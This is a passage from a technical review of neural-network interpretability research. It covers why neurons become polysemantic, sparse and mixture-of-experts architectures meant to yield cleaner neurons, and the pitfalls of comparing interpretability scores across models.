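With four features and two neurons, two features have to share a state, and the loss is the same whether they share a neuron or the silent state, in which no neuron is active. A third neuron lets the model identify every feature, and single-concept neurons become the best solution. With eight features and three neurons, putting two features in each state gives a loss of ln 2 = 0.69. Three single-concept neurons would leave five features in the silent state, for a higher loss of (5/8) ln 5 = 1.01.

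The pressure towards polysemantic neurons therefore comes from having too many features for the available states. In this example, sharing lowers the loss only if there are at least two more features than states.

If some features are more common than others, whether single-concept neurons give the lowest loss depends on how often no neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires on a share p of inputs, no neuron fires on a share T, and one of the features that no neuron represents has frequency q. Assigning that feature to the neuron lowers the loss if p + q is less than T. For a neuron whose concept appears in 1% of inputs, adding a second concept would lower the loss if the unrepresented features together made up 5% of inputs, but not if they made up 0.5%. A model could therefore leave out a huge number of very rare features and still do best with single-concept neurons, as long as those features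 were rare in total.

The example also assumes that each feature predicts a different token. If A and B predicted the same token, a neuron could fire for both without making the prediction worse. Some neurons that look polysemantic from their inputs might be grouping features that support the same prediction.

Letting several neurons fire at once gives a layer more states, but it doesn't make each neuron track one concept. Three neurons that can fire in any combination have eight states, enough to identify eight features with zero loss, but each neuron then has to fire for four of the features. Limiting the layer to one active neuron rules out this kind of code, but it also leaves fewer states, which creates pressure for several features to share the same neuron. A designer who wants to avoid both problems needs sparse activations and a very wide layer. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026)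 tested this combination in a small language model in *Sparse Transformer*. Its neurons had an average AutoInterp score of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a loss-matched baseline.

The example shows that the one-neuron argument doesn't rule out single-concept neurons in a wide enough network. We can't use it to work out how wide a large language model would have to be, because nobody knows how many features the model would need to distinguish.

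### When neurons specialise on their own

Other theoretical work describes conditions under which single-concept neurons are the best solution. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved that two biological constraints push neurons to respond to single factors: activations can't be negative, and both activations and weights use energy. ReLU neurons meet the first constraint, and common penalties on weights and activations resemble the second.

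*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact conditions under which each neuron in a linear autoencoder tracks one variable. The combinations of variables must be sufficiently spread out, but the variables don't have to be statistically independent. For example, suppose a neuron mixes two variables by computing x − y, where x and y lie between 0 and 1. It must add a constant to avoid going negative when x is 0 and y is 1, and the constant uses energy on every input. If x is never smaller than y, the neuron doesn't need the constant, so mixing uses less energy. Whether neurons separate two concepts can therefore depend on which combinations appear in the data, which an architecture doesn't control.

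In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary one-layer MLPs trained on clustered data. Each cluster has its own mean μ and predictive direction v, and the correct output within a cluster depends only on the input's position along v. The network receives no cluster labels.

They prove that in a simplified version of this problem, every neuron specialises early in training, meaning that its weights come to lie almost entirely in the plane of one cluster's μ and v. The proof assumes squared error, unlimited data and tiny random starting weights. It also assumes that all the means and predictive directions are perpendicular to one another and that every cluster uses the same cubic function. Which cluster a neuron specialises in is random, so covering all K clusters takes many more than K neurons. K ln(K/η) neurons are enough to cover them with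 probability at least 1 − η. For example, 196 neurons are enough to cover 25 clusters with 99% probability.

A specialised neuron isn't necessarily monosemantic. If its weights point exactly along one cluster's v, it is perfectly specialised. But inputs from every cluster vary along that direction, so it fires equally for all of them. Abedsoltan and colleagues therefore used a second score:

M = (mean squared activation in the neuron's own cluster) / (sum of the mean squared activations in all clusters)

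They trained networks with 4,096 neurons on 25 clusters, using four activation functions. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two functions of its input together. The results leave out neurons with negligible weights:

| Activation function | Neurons that specialised | Average M of specialised neurons | Specialised neurons with M above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 0.65 | 66% |
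| GeLU | 78% | 0.44 | 46% |
| ReGLU | 44% | 0.95 | 96% |
| SwiGLU | 58% | 0.67 | 72% |

A designer choosing by specialisation would pick GeLU, even though it has the lowest average M. Multiplying the first and last columns shows that about 10% of neurons pass both tests with ReLU, 36% with GeLU, 42% with ReGLU and 41% with SwiGLU. In the most favourable experiment, with 50 clusters and three predictive directions in each, 95% of the ReGLU neurons specialised and their average M was 0.996.

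So an activation function can make nearly every neuron in a network track one cluster. However, M is fairly lenient, because squaring the activations gives weak responses very little weight. The chess neuron, for example, would get 100/108, or 0.93. The setting also favours single-cluster neurons, since the networks minimised squared error and had thousands of neurons for 25 or 50 clusters. Language models minimise cross-entropy and may have far more features than neurons.

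### Mixing by chance

Lecomte and colleagues show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that random starting weights can produce neurons that track several concepts, even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. An earlier post on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, estimates how often this happens.

Its toy model has n features and m neurons, where m is at least n. Each input contains exactly one feature, which the model must reproduce. At first, every feature has a small random weight on every neuron. An L1 penalty on the activations shrinks the smaller weights to zero, so each feature tends to end up on the neuron where its weight was largest at the start.

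For any two features, the chance that this is the same neuron is 1/m. Half the time, their weights have the same sign. The features then interfere, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. The other half of the time, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. A ReLU on the output keeps the two apart, so sharing costs nothing and both features stay. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is roughly

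(n²/2) × (1/m) × (1/2) = n²/(4m)

This formula closely fitted the results of experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. It predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in the narrowest network and four in the widest. A designer would need more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 for every feature, to expect fewer than one polysemantic neuron. Doubling the number of features would quadruple the number of neurons needed.

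The estimate may not apply to neurons in a transformer. The toy model's neurons can be negative, while a ReLU neuron can't represent one feature with positive activations and another with negative ones. The researchers suggest that sharing a neuron might be harmless for other reasons, for example if the context always shows which of two features is present. The model also assumes that features never occur together. One reader of the post predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero, if they often did. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters, but considered it fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together.

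This kind of mixing depends on the starting weights, so it might be fixable without changing the architecture. The post proposes copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and training for a few more steps. Ideally, each copy would then take over one of the two features. The researchers had not tested this.

A designer would first need to know why a neuron responds to several concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that polysemantic responses alone don't show what caused them. If the network has too few neurons for its features, a wider layer should help. If two features came to share a neuron by chance, widening is an inefficient remedy, and a change to the training might work better. If the neuron belongs to a group like the 65 in Jermyn and colleagues' networks, separating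 its features could make the model worse. A single-concept score could be equally low in all three cases.

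## What have later architectures built for cleaner neurons achieved?

Korznikov and colleagues built the Sparse Transformer, a small model with wide layers and sparse activations. Its neurons scored far better than those of ordinary models. Mixture-of-experts models apply a similar idea at a much larger scale, but researchers disagree about how clean these models' parts are.

### How the Sparse Transformer works

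The Sparse Transformer has five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers. Its MLP block computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where TopK keeps the K largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. With K = 2, for example, activations of (0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.6) become (0.9, 0, 0.7, 0). The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer and K is 8, so about one neuron in a thousand fires on any given token.

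TopK sets small activations to exactly zero, so later rescaling can't restore them as it could with SoLU, which only shrank them. The block's output is a sum of at most eight fixed vectors, one for each active neuron, so someone who reads the activations sees everything the block passes on.

Korznikov and colleagues trained the model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Wide TopK layers tend to accumulate dead neurons, which almost never fire, so every 1,000 steps the researchers gave new random weights to any neuron that fired on fewer than five tokens in a million.

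### Width against sparsity

They trained 35 models, covering every combination of seven widths and five levels of sparsity. The width multiplier M, which is the number of neurons per dimension of the residual stream, ranged from 1 to 64. K was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

According to this formula, doubling the width lowers the loss by 2.6%, and doubling K lowers it by 1.0%. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide would offset that increase.

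The formula accounts for 94% of the variance in loss, but it is still rough. For the main model (M = 32, K = 8), it gives a loss of 1.44, while the measured loss was 1.466. That error is more than half the effect the formula assigns to cutting K from 64 to 8 at this width. Going from an ordinary model to K = 8 takes more extra width than going from K = 64 to K = 8. The ordinary model that matched the main model's loss had 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many as the main model.

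Korznikov and colleagues chose the main model because it was the sparsest one with an acceptable share of dead neurons (3.5%, compared with 22.9% for the model with twice the width and the same K). They didn't use AutoInterp scores to choose it, so its score isn't inflated by picking the best of 35 results. However, they report a score for only one sparse model, so it's unclear whether K = 16 or K = 64 would have given equally clean neurons.

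### The neurons' scores

Korznikov and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen neurons by detection, with descriptions based on top-activating examples and GPT-4o-mini as both describer and judge. Ten of the 20 test passages for each neuron activated it, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows how far each model got from chance (0%) to a perfect score (100%):

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval | Progress from chance to perfect |
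|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 | 13% |
| Ordinary, loss-matched | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 | 21% |
| Ordinary, width-matched | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 | 33% |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 | 73% |

Korznikov and colleagues describe the result as a 43% improvement over the loss-matched model. That figure understates the difference because guessing would score 0.5. The Sparse Transformer scored 0.366 above chance and the loss-matched model 0.105, a ratio of about 3.5. Given the intervals, the ratio could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 8, but there is little doubt that the sparse neurons scored higher.

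Most of the improvement seems to come from sparsity. Widening an ordinary model to 8,192 neurons accounts for 0.06 of the 0.26 difference from the loss-matched model, and adding TopK accounts for the other 0.20.

### Weak activations

The ten activating passages came from across the activation range, and each passage's chance of selection was proportional to its activation. For the chess neuron from earlier, 64% of the activating passages would be about baking or shipping, because those topics contribute 1,800 of its 2,800 units of activation. The description "chess" would then score 0.68, so the test does penalise this neuron.

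The measure would be much more lenient if the unrelated activations were weaker. If baking and shipping activated the neuron at 0.5 instead of 2, they would make up only 31% of the activating passages. "Chess" would then score 0.84, although nine in ten of the snippets that activate the neuron would still be about something else. An average of 0.866 is therefore compatible with many weak, unrelated activations.

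Korznikov and colleagues also published examples for 20 random neurons at peak activation, about half of peak and about a tenth of peak. They found a specific concept for each neuron. One fires on "lesson" in phrases such as "learned a hard lesson", and it fires weakly on phrases such as "learned that", which fit the same idea. Another fires on the colon or dash that introduces a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:". At a tenth of its peak, it also fires on the first word of "It was foolish to throw the telephone away", which has no obvious connection. So some weak activations are still mixed, even though TopK keeps only the eight largest activations.

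### Circuits for single predictions

The researchers next looked for circuits. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 98%. They ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small group that could reproduce it, using two measures:

- Faithfulness is the probability of the target word with every neuron outside the circuit silenced, divided by its normal probability.
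- Completeness is the same ratio with only the circuit's neurons silenced, so a lower value is better.

A circuit of 11 neurons had a faithfulness of 0.96 and a completeness of 0.20. Silencing 11 random neurons barely changed the prediction. Some neurons in the circuit fire on words such as "something" and "to", some represent a hungry character, and others make verbs, especially "eat", more likely. Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

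They repeated the search for 15 more prompts. For 14 of them, 50 neurons or fewer reached a faithfulness of 0.95, with a median of 12. But even when a circuit can produce a prediction alone, other parts of the model may also produce it. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", yet silencing them left 91% of the word's probability. Silencing 20-neuron circuits removed at least 80% of the predicted word's probability for 11 of the 16 prompts.

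Each of these circuits explains one word that the model predicted after one prompt with at least 80% confidence. This is a narrower task than the subject–verb agreement that Arora and colleagues traced to about 200 ordinary neurons in a much larger model.

The ordinary models didn't get the same test, so the circuits don't show that the Sparse Transformer is easier to analyse. The loss-matched model might need hundreds of neurons for the same prompts, or only a few more than 12. The Sparse Transformer's circuits are also small partly because its design lets at most eight neurons in each layer, 40 in total, fire on the last token.

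### One seed and simple stories

All 35 models started from the same random seed and saw the data in the same order. The intervals in the table therefore reflect variation from sampling neurons, not variation between training runs. A difference of 0.26 would probably remain with a different seed, but the smaller differences between the ordinary models might not.

The simplicity of the text is a more serious limitation. Korznikov and colleagues say that the neurons specialise in surface patterns, characters' states and the conventions of simple stories, and that a model this small can't represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. Children's stories contain relatively few concepts. In the theoretical examples, neurons became mixed when there were too many features for the available states, so 8,192 neurons per layer may be plenty for TinyStories but far too few for text from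 across the internet.

### Compressing a sparse layer

Because the sparse neurons are fairly clean, researchers can use them to study how mixed neurons arise. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192 neurons in the model's middle layer. The copy was good but inexact, with a squared error of about 8% of the size of the original output.

To find which dense neurons corresponded to each sparse neuron, they averaged the dense neurons' activations over the tokens on which that sparse neuron fired. For each sparse neuron, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's total. One dense neuron combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and time expressions after "upon".

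The result fits superposition well, since each feature involves fairly few neurons while each neuron is involved in many features. But the method probably overstates how much neurons mix features, because up to eight sparse neurons fire on the same token, and the method links a dense neuron to all of them even if it responds to only one.

This also affects their finding that sparse neurons which often fire together map to similar sets of dense neurons. Such sparse neurons would do so to some extent in any network, because their averages come from many of the same tokens. Comparing weights partly avoids this problem. The researchers averaged the weights of the sparse neurons linked to each dense neuron and compared the result with the dense neuron's own weights. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, against 0.15 for a shuffled version.

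Known neurons can also be used to check the results of interpretability tools. When an SAE was used to recover the output vectors of the middle layer's neurons, its closest matches had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465, even though it had the right number of latents and the right sparsity. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

### Mixture-of-experts designs

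A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer contains several separate MLPs, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. As Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, point out, this is equivalent to one very wide MLP in which most neurons are zero:

output = ω₁W₁z₁ + ω₂W₂z₂ + …

Here zⱼ is the vector of neuron activations in expert j, Wⱼ is that expert's output matrix, and ωⱼ is the weight the router gives that expert, which is zero for experts that don't run.

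Nearly every neuron in the experts that do run is still active, however, if the activation function is GeLU. Yang and colleagues' design, MoE-X, uses ReLU instead, which reduced the average number of active neurons in their chess model from about 4,091 to 166. Its router also favours the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. To avoid running every expert, the router estimates this from the mean and spread of each expert's weights.

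Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, gave each layer 262,144 experts, reasoning that with few experts, each would have to cover many unrelated topics. To save memory, one version of Monet stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and makes an expert from each possible pair. All 512 experts that share a first half therefore have the same neurons with the same activations, so this version has far fewer separately learned parts than experts.

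Park and colleagues support their claim of single-concept experts partly with examples. They label one expert "Chemical Compounds", and its strongest examples include "SO2 and SO3" but also "Formula F1 and Formula F2", which seem to be names of mixtures. The expert may respond to letters followed by numbers in anything called a formula. Like the SoLU ratings, a list of strongest examples gives little evidence about what else an expert does.

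Yang and colleagues compared these designs on models trained to predict the moves in records of chess games. Chess suits this comparison because the board state provides a known list of properties. The coverage score is the F1 of the neuron that best detects each property, averaged over the properties. F1 is high only if the neuron fires for most positions with the property and for few without it. The reconstruction score measures how well the board can be reconstructed from all the neurons together.

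| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model (GPT-2 style) | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, better version | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch Transformer (a standard MoE) | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

All these models predicted moves about equally well. SoLU and Monet, both designed for interpretability, scored below the ordinary model, while the Switch Transformer, designed for efficiency, scored above it. Yang and colleagues conclude that many claims of improved interpretability lack strong empirical support. They suspect Monet scored lower because its experts share parts and can't work independently.

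MoE-X clearly beat the Switch Transformer only on reconstruction, and most of that gain came from ReLU. ReLU experts with a standard router already scored 0.829 on reconstruction, and the new router added 0.011.

The comparison with the ordinary model also favours the MoE designs. Yang and colleagues matched the models by the number of parameters in use at one time, which gave the ordinary model 4,096 neurons in the layer and MoE-X 16,384. Coverage depends only on the best neuron for each property, so a model with four times as many neurons has more chances to produce a good detector, even if its typical neuron is no cleaner.

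Their test on ordinary text avoids this problem. They scored 1,000 random neurons by detection, using ten activating passages from each tenth of the activation range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. The small version of MoE-X scored about as well as an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, and the medium version scored higher. These scores are better evidence of clean neurons than the chess results, though the medium version's advantage may be partly due to its size.

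### Are the experts in large models clean?

Many large language models already use a mixture-of-experts architecture to reduce costs. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested whether this architecture has made the models' neurons cleaner, using 12 models and 58 concepts, from parts of speech to elements of computer code. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier that could read only k neurons. If one neuron is enough to identify the concept, the model has something close to a dedicated neuron for it.

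The MoE models scored higher than the dense ones, and the difference was largest when k was 1. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, scored higher than a dense model from the same family that uses 7 billion. Scores were also higher in models that run a smaller share of their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6% of its experts, scored higher than Mixtral, which runs 25%.

Part of this advantage may come from the search method. Herbst and colleagues searched every layer, and every expert in the MoE models, and kept the best result for each concept. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, so they could choose from 6,144 experts, compared with 48 MLPs in an ordinary model of the same depth.

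They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. They acknowledge that the router has already done some of the sorting, and this can raise F1 even when no neuron is clean. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert show the concept, a classifier that always predicts the concept gets an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 when positive and negative tokens are equal in number. Unless the classes are rebalanced after routing, a high score could partly reflect the router's sorting.

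The test also involves choosing a concept first and then finding a neuron that detects it. A neuron that picks out LaTeX brackets perfectly might also fire for recipes, and this would not show up if the test tokens included no recipes. Herbst and colleagues don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

They also had a language model describe whole experts, and found that most descriptions were good predictors of which text strongly involved an expert. For example, one expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, argue instead that individual experts are polysemantic, while the path a token takes through the experts in successive layers has a single meaning. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models Herbst and colleagues studied, a colon takes different paths in a Python type annotation, before a list and in a time such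 as 10:30.

The two views may be compatible. Herbst and colleagues described each expert using the text where it had the largest effect on the residual stream, while Ye and colleagues tracked the router's first choice for each token, however small the expert's effect. An expert, like a neuron, could have one clear role where its effect is largest and many others where its effect is smaller.

The evidence for single-meaning paths also has a weakness, because groups this narrow would tend to contain similar tokens under almost any scheme. Ye and colleagues grouped about 10 million tokens by their paths through nine layers of GPT-OSS-20B, which has 32 experts per layer and so allows 32⁹ paths, or about 35 trillion. When they instead grouped tokens by the part of the residual stream that the router can't read, at least 95% of the groups were also interpretable, but those groups mostly repeated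 a single token. Groups based on what the router reads contained about four different tokens in every ten, including words from different languages with related meanings.

### Scoring only the best neurons

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, tried to get clean neurons by changing how a network learns. Most networks send error signals backwards through all their layers. In a forward-forward network, each layer learns from its own objective. The objective here rewards strong activations for a pair of images from the same broad category and weak activations for a mismatched pair. Each category has its own group of neurons. Tang and colleagues trained three such layers on image embeddings from CLIP.

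To evaluate the neurons, they computed essentially the Clarity score from each neuron's 20 strongest images and kept only the highest-scoring neurons. A language model then captioned each neuron's 20 images and wrote a one-sentence explanation of what the images had in common. Two models judged whether the explanation fitted each image. Across 430 selected neurons, the explanation fitted 83% of images according to one judge and 82% according to the other.

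These figures are almost no guide to the typical neuron. Suppose only 30 neurons in a layer of 1,000 are clean. Choosing the 20 with the most similar images would probably yield 20 clean neurons and a score near 100%, as it would if all 1,000 were clean. An ordinary network might score as well, but Tang and colleagues report no baseline.

They also used the same 20 images to select a neuron, explain it and test the explanation. Because the test included no images that leave the neuron inactive, an explanation as vague as "a photograph of an object" could get a perfect score. The two judges agreed on 91% of images, which shows that they applied the explanations consistently. To find out whether the training method produces cleaner neurons, the researchers would need to score a random sample of neurons from both their network and an ordinary one, using new images that include some that leave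 the neuron inactive.

### Splitting neurons after training

DUNE, Bağcı and colleagues' method, splits the mixed neurons of a trained model without changing what the model computes. It finds the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to each activation. It then groups inputs with similar contributions into clusters, each of which should correspond to a concept, and divides the neuron's incoming weights among subunits, one per cluster. Suppose a neuron computes 2a + 2b + c before its nonlinear function, where a is active for dogs, b for violins and c for both. DUNE could split it into 2a + 0.5c for dogs and 2b + 0.5c for violins, which always add up to the original value.

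In DINOv2, an image model, DUNE raised the average similarity of the examples that activate a unit most strongly from 0.36 to 0.65 and left classification accuracy unchanged at 84.3%. A measure that covers the whole dataset also rose, from 0.10 to 0.34, so the improvement isn't confined to the strongest activations. But the subunits are active on most inputs, often with negative values, and subunits of different neurons may represent the same concept. The next layer still receives only the sum of each neuron's subunits, so DUNE makes a mixed neuron easier to describe without making the network use cleaner neurons.

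## Can the scores of different architectures be compared?

The fairest comparisons so far changed one part of a model, such as the activation function, and kept the rest the same. Rankings of models that differ in many ways are less reliable. People can pass some tests by elimination, and this works better for some models than others. Superposition affects neurons more in some models than in others. Automated scores can be almost as high for a network with random weights as for a trained one. The mix of single-concept and polysemantic neurons also seems to change with a model's size.

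### Early rankings of image models

In 2017, *Network Dissection* ranked four convolutional networks by how many of their units matched a labelled concept closely enough to count as detectors. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, describe it as the first framework, to their knowledge, for comparing the interpretability of different models. They object that its list of concepts is limited and that a unit can match a labelled concept without being easy for people to understand. Counting detectors also favours wide layers. A layer with 200 detectors among 2,000 units scores higher than one with 150 among 500, even though a unit in the second layer is three times as likely to be a detector.

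Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested directly how well people understood units, without using a list of concepts. They randomly chose 84 units from each of nine models. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it very strongly and nine that did so very weakly. Participants then had to pick which of two new images, one from each end of the range, activated the unit strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

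The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 times as many images as others. Participants scored about 80% on all of them, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. They scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Zimmermann and colleagues had decided that a difference of 10 percentage points would matter in practice, and they found none that large.

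Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers repeated the test on two of the models with new images from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. The units that people had understood best in the easier test weren't necessarily the ones they understood best in the harder one. A ranking based on the easier test might therefore not hold for weaker activations.

Zimmermann and colleagues also had to compare different kinds of units. In most of the convolutional networks, they sampled from convolution layers, normalization layers and the outputs of whole blocks. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, they sampled only from the feedforward layers. Scores can also depend on the depth of the sampled layers. In the two models trained with CLIP's method of matching images to captions, later layers were much easier to understand than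 early ones, while most of the other models showed no substantial trend. Sampling only late layers would therefore raise the CLIP models' scores.

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. They hoped that an automated measure would eventually let designers optimise models for interpretability directly, which would expose the measure to Goodhart effects. *Measuring Per-unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) later automated the test by replacing the participants with a measure of how similar images look. According to Colin and colleagues, the automated scores correlate with human answers, but the differences in scores between models come mainly from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret.

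A difference in average scores can come from a small share of the units. Suppose 90% of the units in each of two models score 85%. If the other 10% score 80% in one model and 50% in the other, the averages are 84.5% and 81.5%. The first model looks better by three points, although a typical unit is equally clear in both.

### Answering by elimination

In Zimmermann and colleagues' test, a participant can sometimes answer correctly without knowing what a unit responds to. For example, if the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the two new images does too, the other is probably the right answer.

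To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of each unit's activation range, which reveal little or nothing about what the unit responds to. They kept the weakly activating images. If the test measured only understanding of the unit, accuracy should have dropped to 50%. Instead, participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/32, with margins of error of about two points.

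The original study had scored ResNet-50 slightly higher than ViT-B/32. These baselines can be used to correct the scores in two ways:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points above that baseline | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Progress from baseline to 100% | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues subtract the baseline, as in the third row, and conclude that the ranking reverses. The fourth row suggests a tie, on the assumption that people recognise the concept in a share u of the trials and otherwise match the baseline b, their accuracy with uninformative images. Their overall accuracy is then u + (1 − u)b, and solving for u gives the percentages in the last row.

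Sampling error is also large compared with these differences. In Zimmermann and colleagues' pilot study, the standard deviation of scores across units was 15 points. With 84 units per model, that gives a margin of error of about 4.5 points for the difference between two models, not counting error in the baselines. The control experiment therefore removes the reason for preferring ResNet-50, but doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

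### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two tests in which participants can't find the answer by eliminating a wrong option. In both, participants see images that strongly activate a unit, heatmaps of where the unit is active in those images, and a synthetic image optimised to activate it. In the first test, they click where they expect the unit to be active on a new image. In the second, they describe the unit in their own words.

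The units were SAE latents from the last layer of each of the six models, all vision transformers. Two models were trained on labelled images, and the other four were foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from large datasets. To test comparable latents, the researchers chose 559 images and took the three latents that mattered most for classifying each one. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

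The localizability score compares each click with the heatmap for the new image. It is 100 for a click on the most active point, 50 for a point of average activity and 0 for the least active point. Plausibility uses CLIP to measure how well a description matches crops of the activating images, and a mismatched description would score about 0.19. CLIP was also one of the models tested, but six other encoders gave similar plausibility scores. Agreement measures how similar the descriptions from different people are.

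| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |

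All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on all three measures of interpretability. People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a model. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on localizability and agreement.

The comparison includes only one supervised model of matching size, and its results depend partly on the method used to draw the heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a second method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and the smaller supervised model, ViT-S, fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. Choosing latents by their importance for classifying labelled images may also favour models trained on labels.

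Two properties of the models were closely related to the scores. The first was locality, or how concentrated a latent's activity is in a small part of the image. It correlated with localizability (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). People can see exactly where to look when the activity is concentrated, but have to guess what large regions have in common when it is diffuse.

The way clicks are scored doesn't seem to explain this result, since it puts concentrated latents at a disadvantage. When most of the activity in a heatmap is in one small area, the average activity is usually at a high percentile. If it is at the 80th percentile, 80% of random clicks fall below it, and random clicks score 35 on average rather than 50. Chance levels therefore still differ between models, but latents with a lower chance level tended to score higher anyway.

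The second property was agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Its correlations with the three scores were 0.84 to 0.85 on one dataset of such judgements and 0.6 to 0.71 on another, where they were not statistically significant. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly, didn't predict interpretability.

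With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant, so these results are suggestive at best. The conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to performance is equally tentative. The scores' correlations with performance were between −0.48 and −0.60 for image classification, and between −0.54 and −0.77 for segmentation (dividing an image into labelled regions). None was significant, but a real trade-off could easily produce these correlations.

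### When neurons hide differences between models

Colin and colleagues used SAE latents because their earlier paper, *Choosing the Right Basis for Interpretability* (2024), found that comparing neurons can hide differences between convolutional networks, since superposition affects some models more than others.

For example, suppose people can recognise 90% of the features in model A but only 60% of those in model B. Suppose also that superposition is stronger in A, so a single feature dominates only half of A's neurons, compared with three quarters of B's. If people can't interpret any of the other neurons, they will understand 45% of the neurons in each model (0.9 × 0.5 and 0.6 × 0.75). The models get the same neuron score even though A's features are much easier to recognise.

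Whether this is a bias depends on the purpose of the comparison. The two models are equally good for a designer who wants clean neurons. But A is better for someone who plans to analyse the model with SAEs, and the neuron scores don't reflect this advantage.

SAEs also introduce differences between models, because they fit some models better than others. Colin and colleagues trained SAEs that explained 72% of the variance in ViT-B's activations and 90% in SigLIP's. When they trained a second SAE on each model from a different random seed, only about half of the latents for CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match in the second SAE, compared with 84% for DINOv2. The unmatched latents don't seem to have distorted the ranking much, because leaving them out changed each model's localizability by at most 3.3 points.

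### Scores for random networks

Another way to test a score is to apply it to an untrained network. If that network scores as high as a trained one, the score can't be evidence of what training or a particular design has achieved.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of language models. They used models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

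- the trained model;
- the same model at the start of training, with its original random weights;
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, either with or without the token embeddings;
- a control in which every token received a new random embedding each time it appeared, so that the model couldn't tell which token it was.

They then scored 100 latents from each SAE with AutoInterp, mainly by fuzzing (the test with marked tokens). The random networks often scored similarly to the trained models, especially at larger sizes, while the control scored close to chance. The random networks were also closer to the trained models than to the control on two measures of reconstruction quality, explained variance and cosine similarity.

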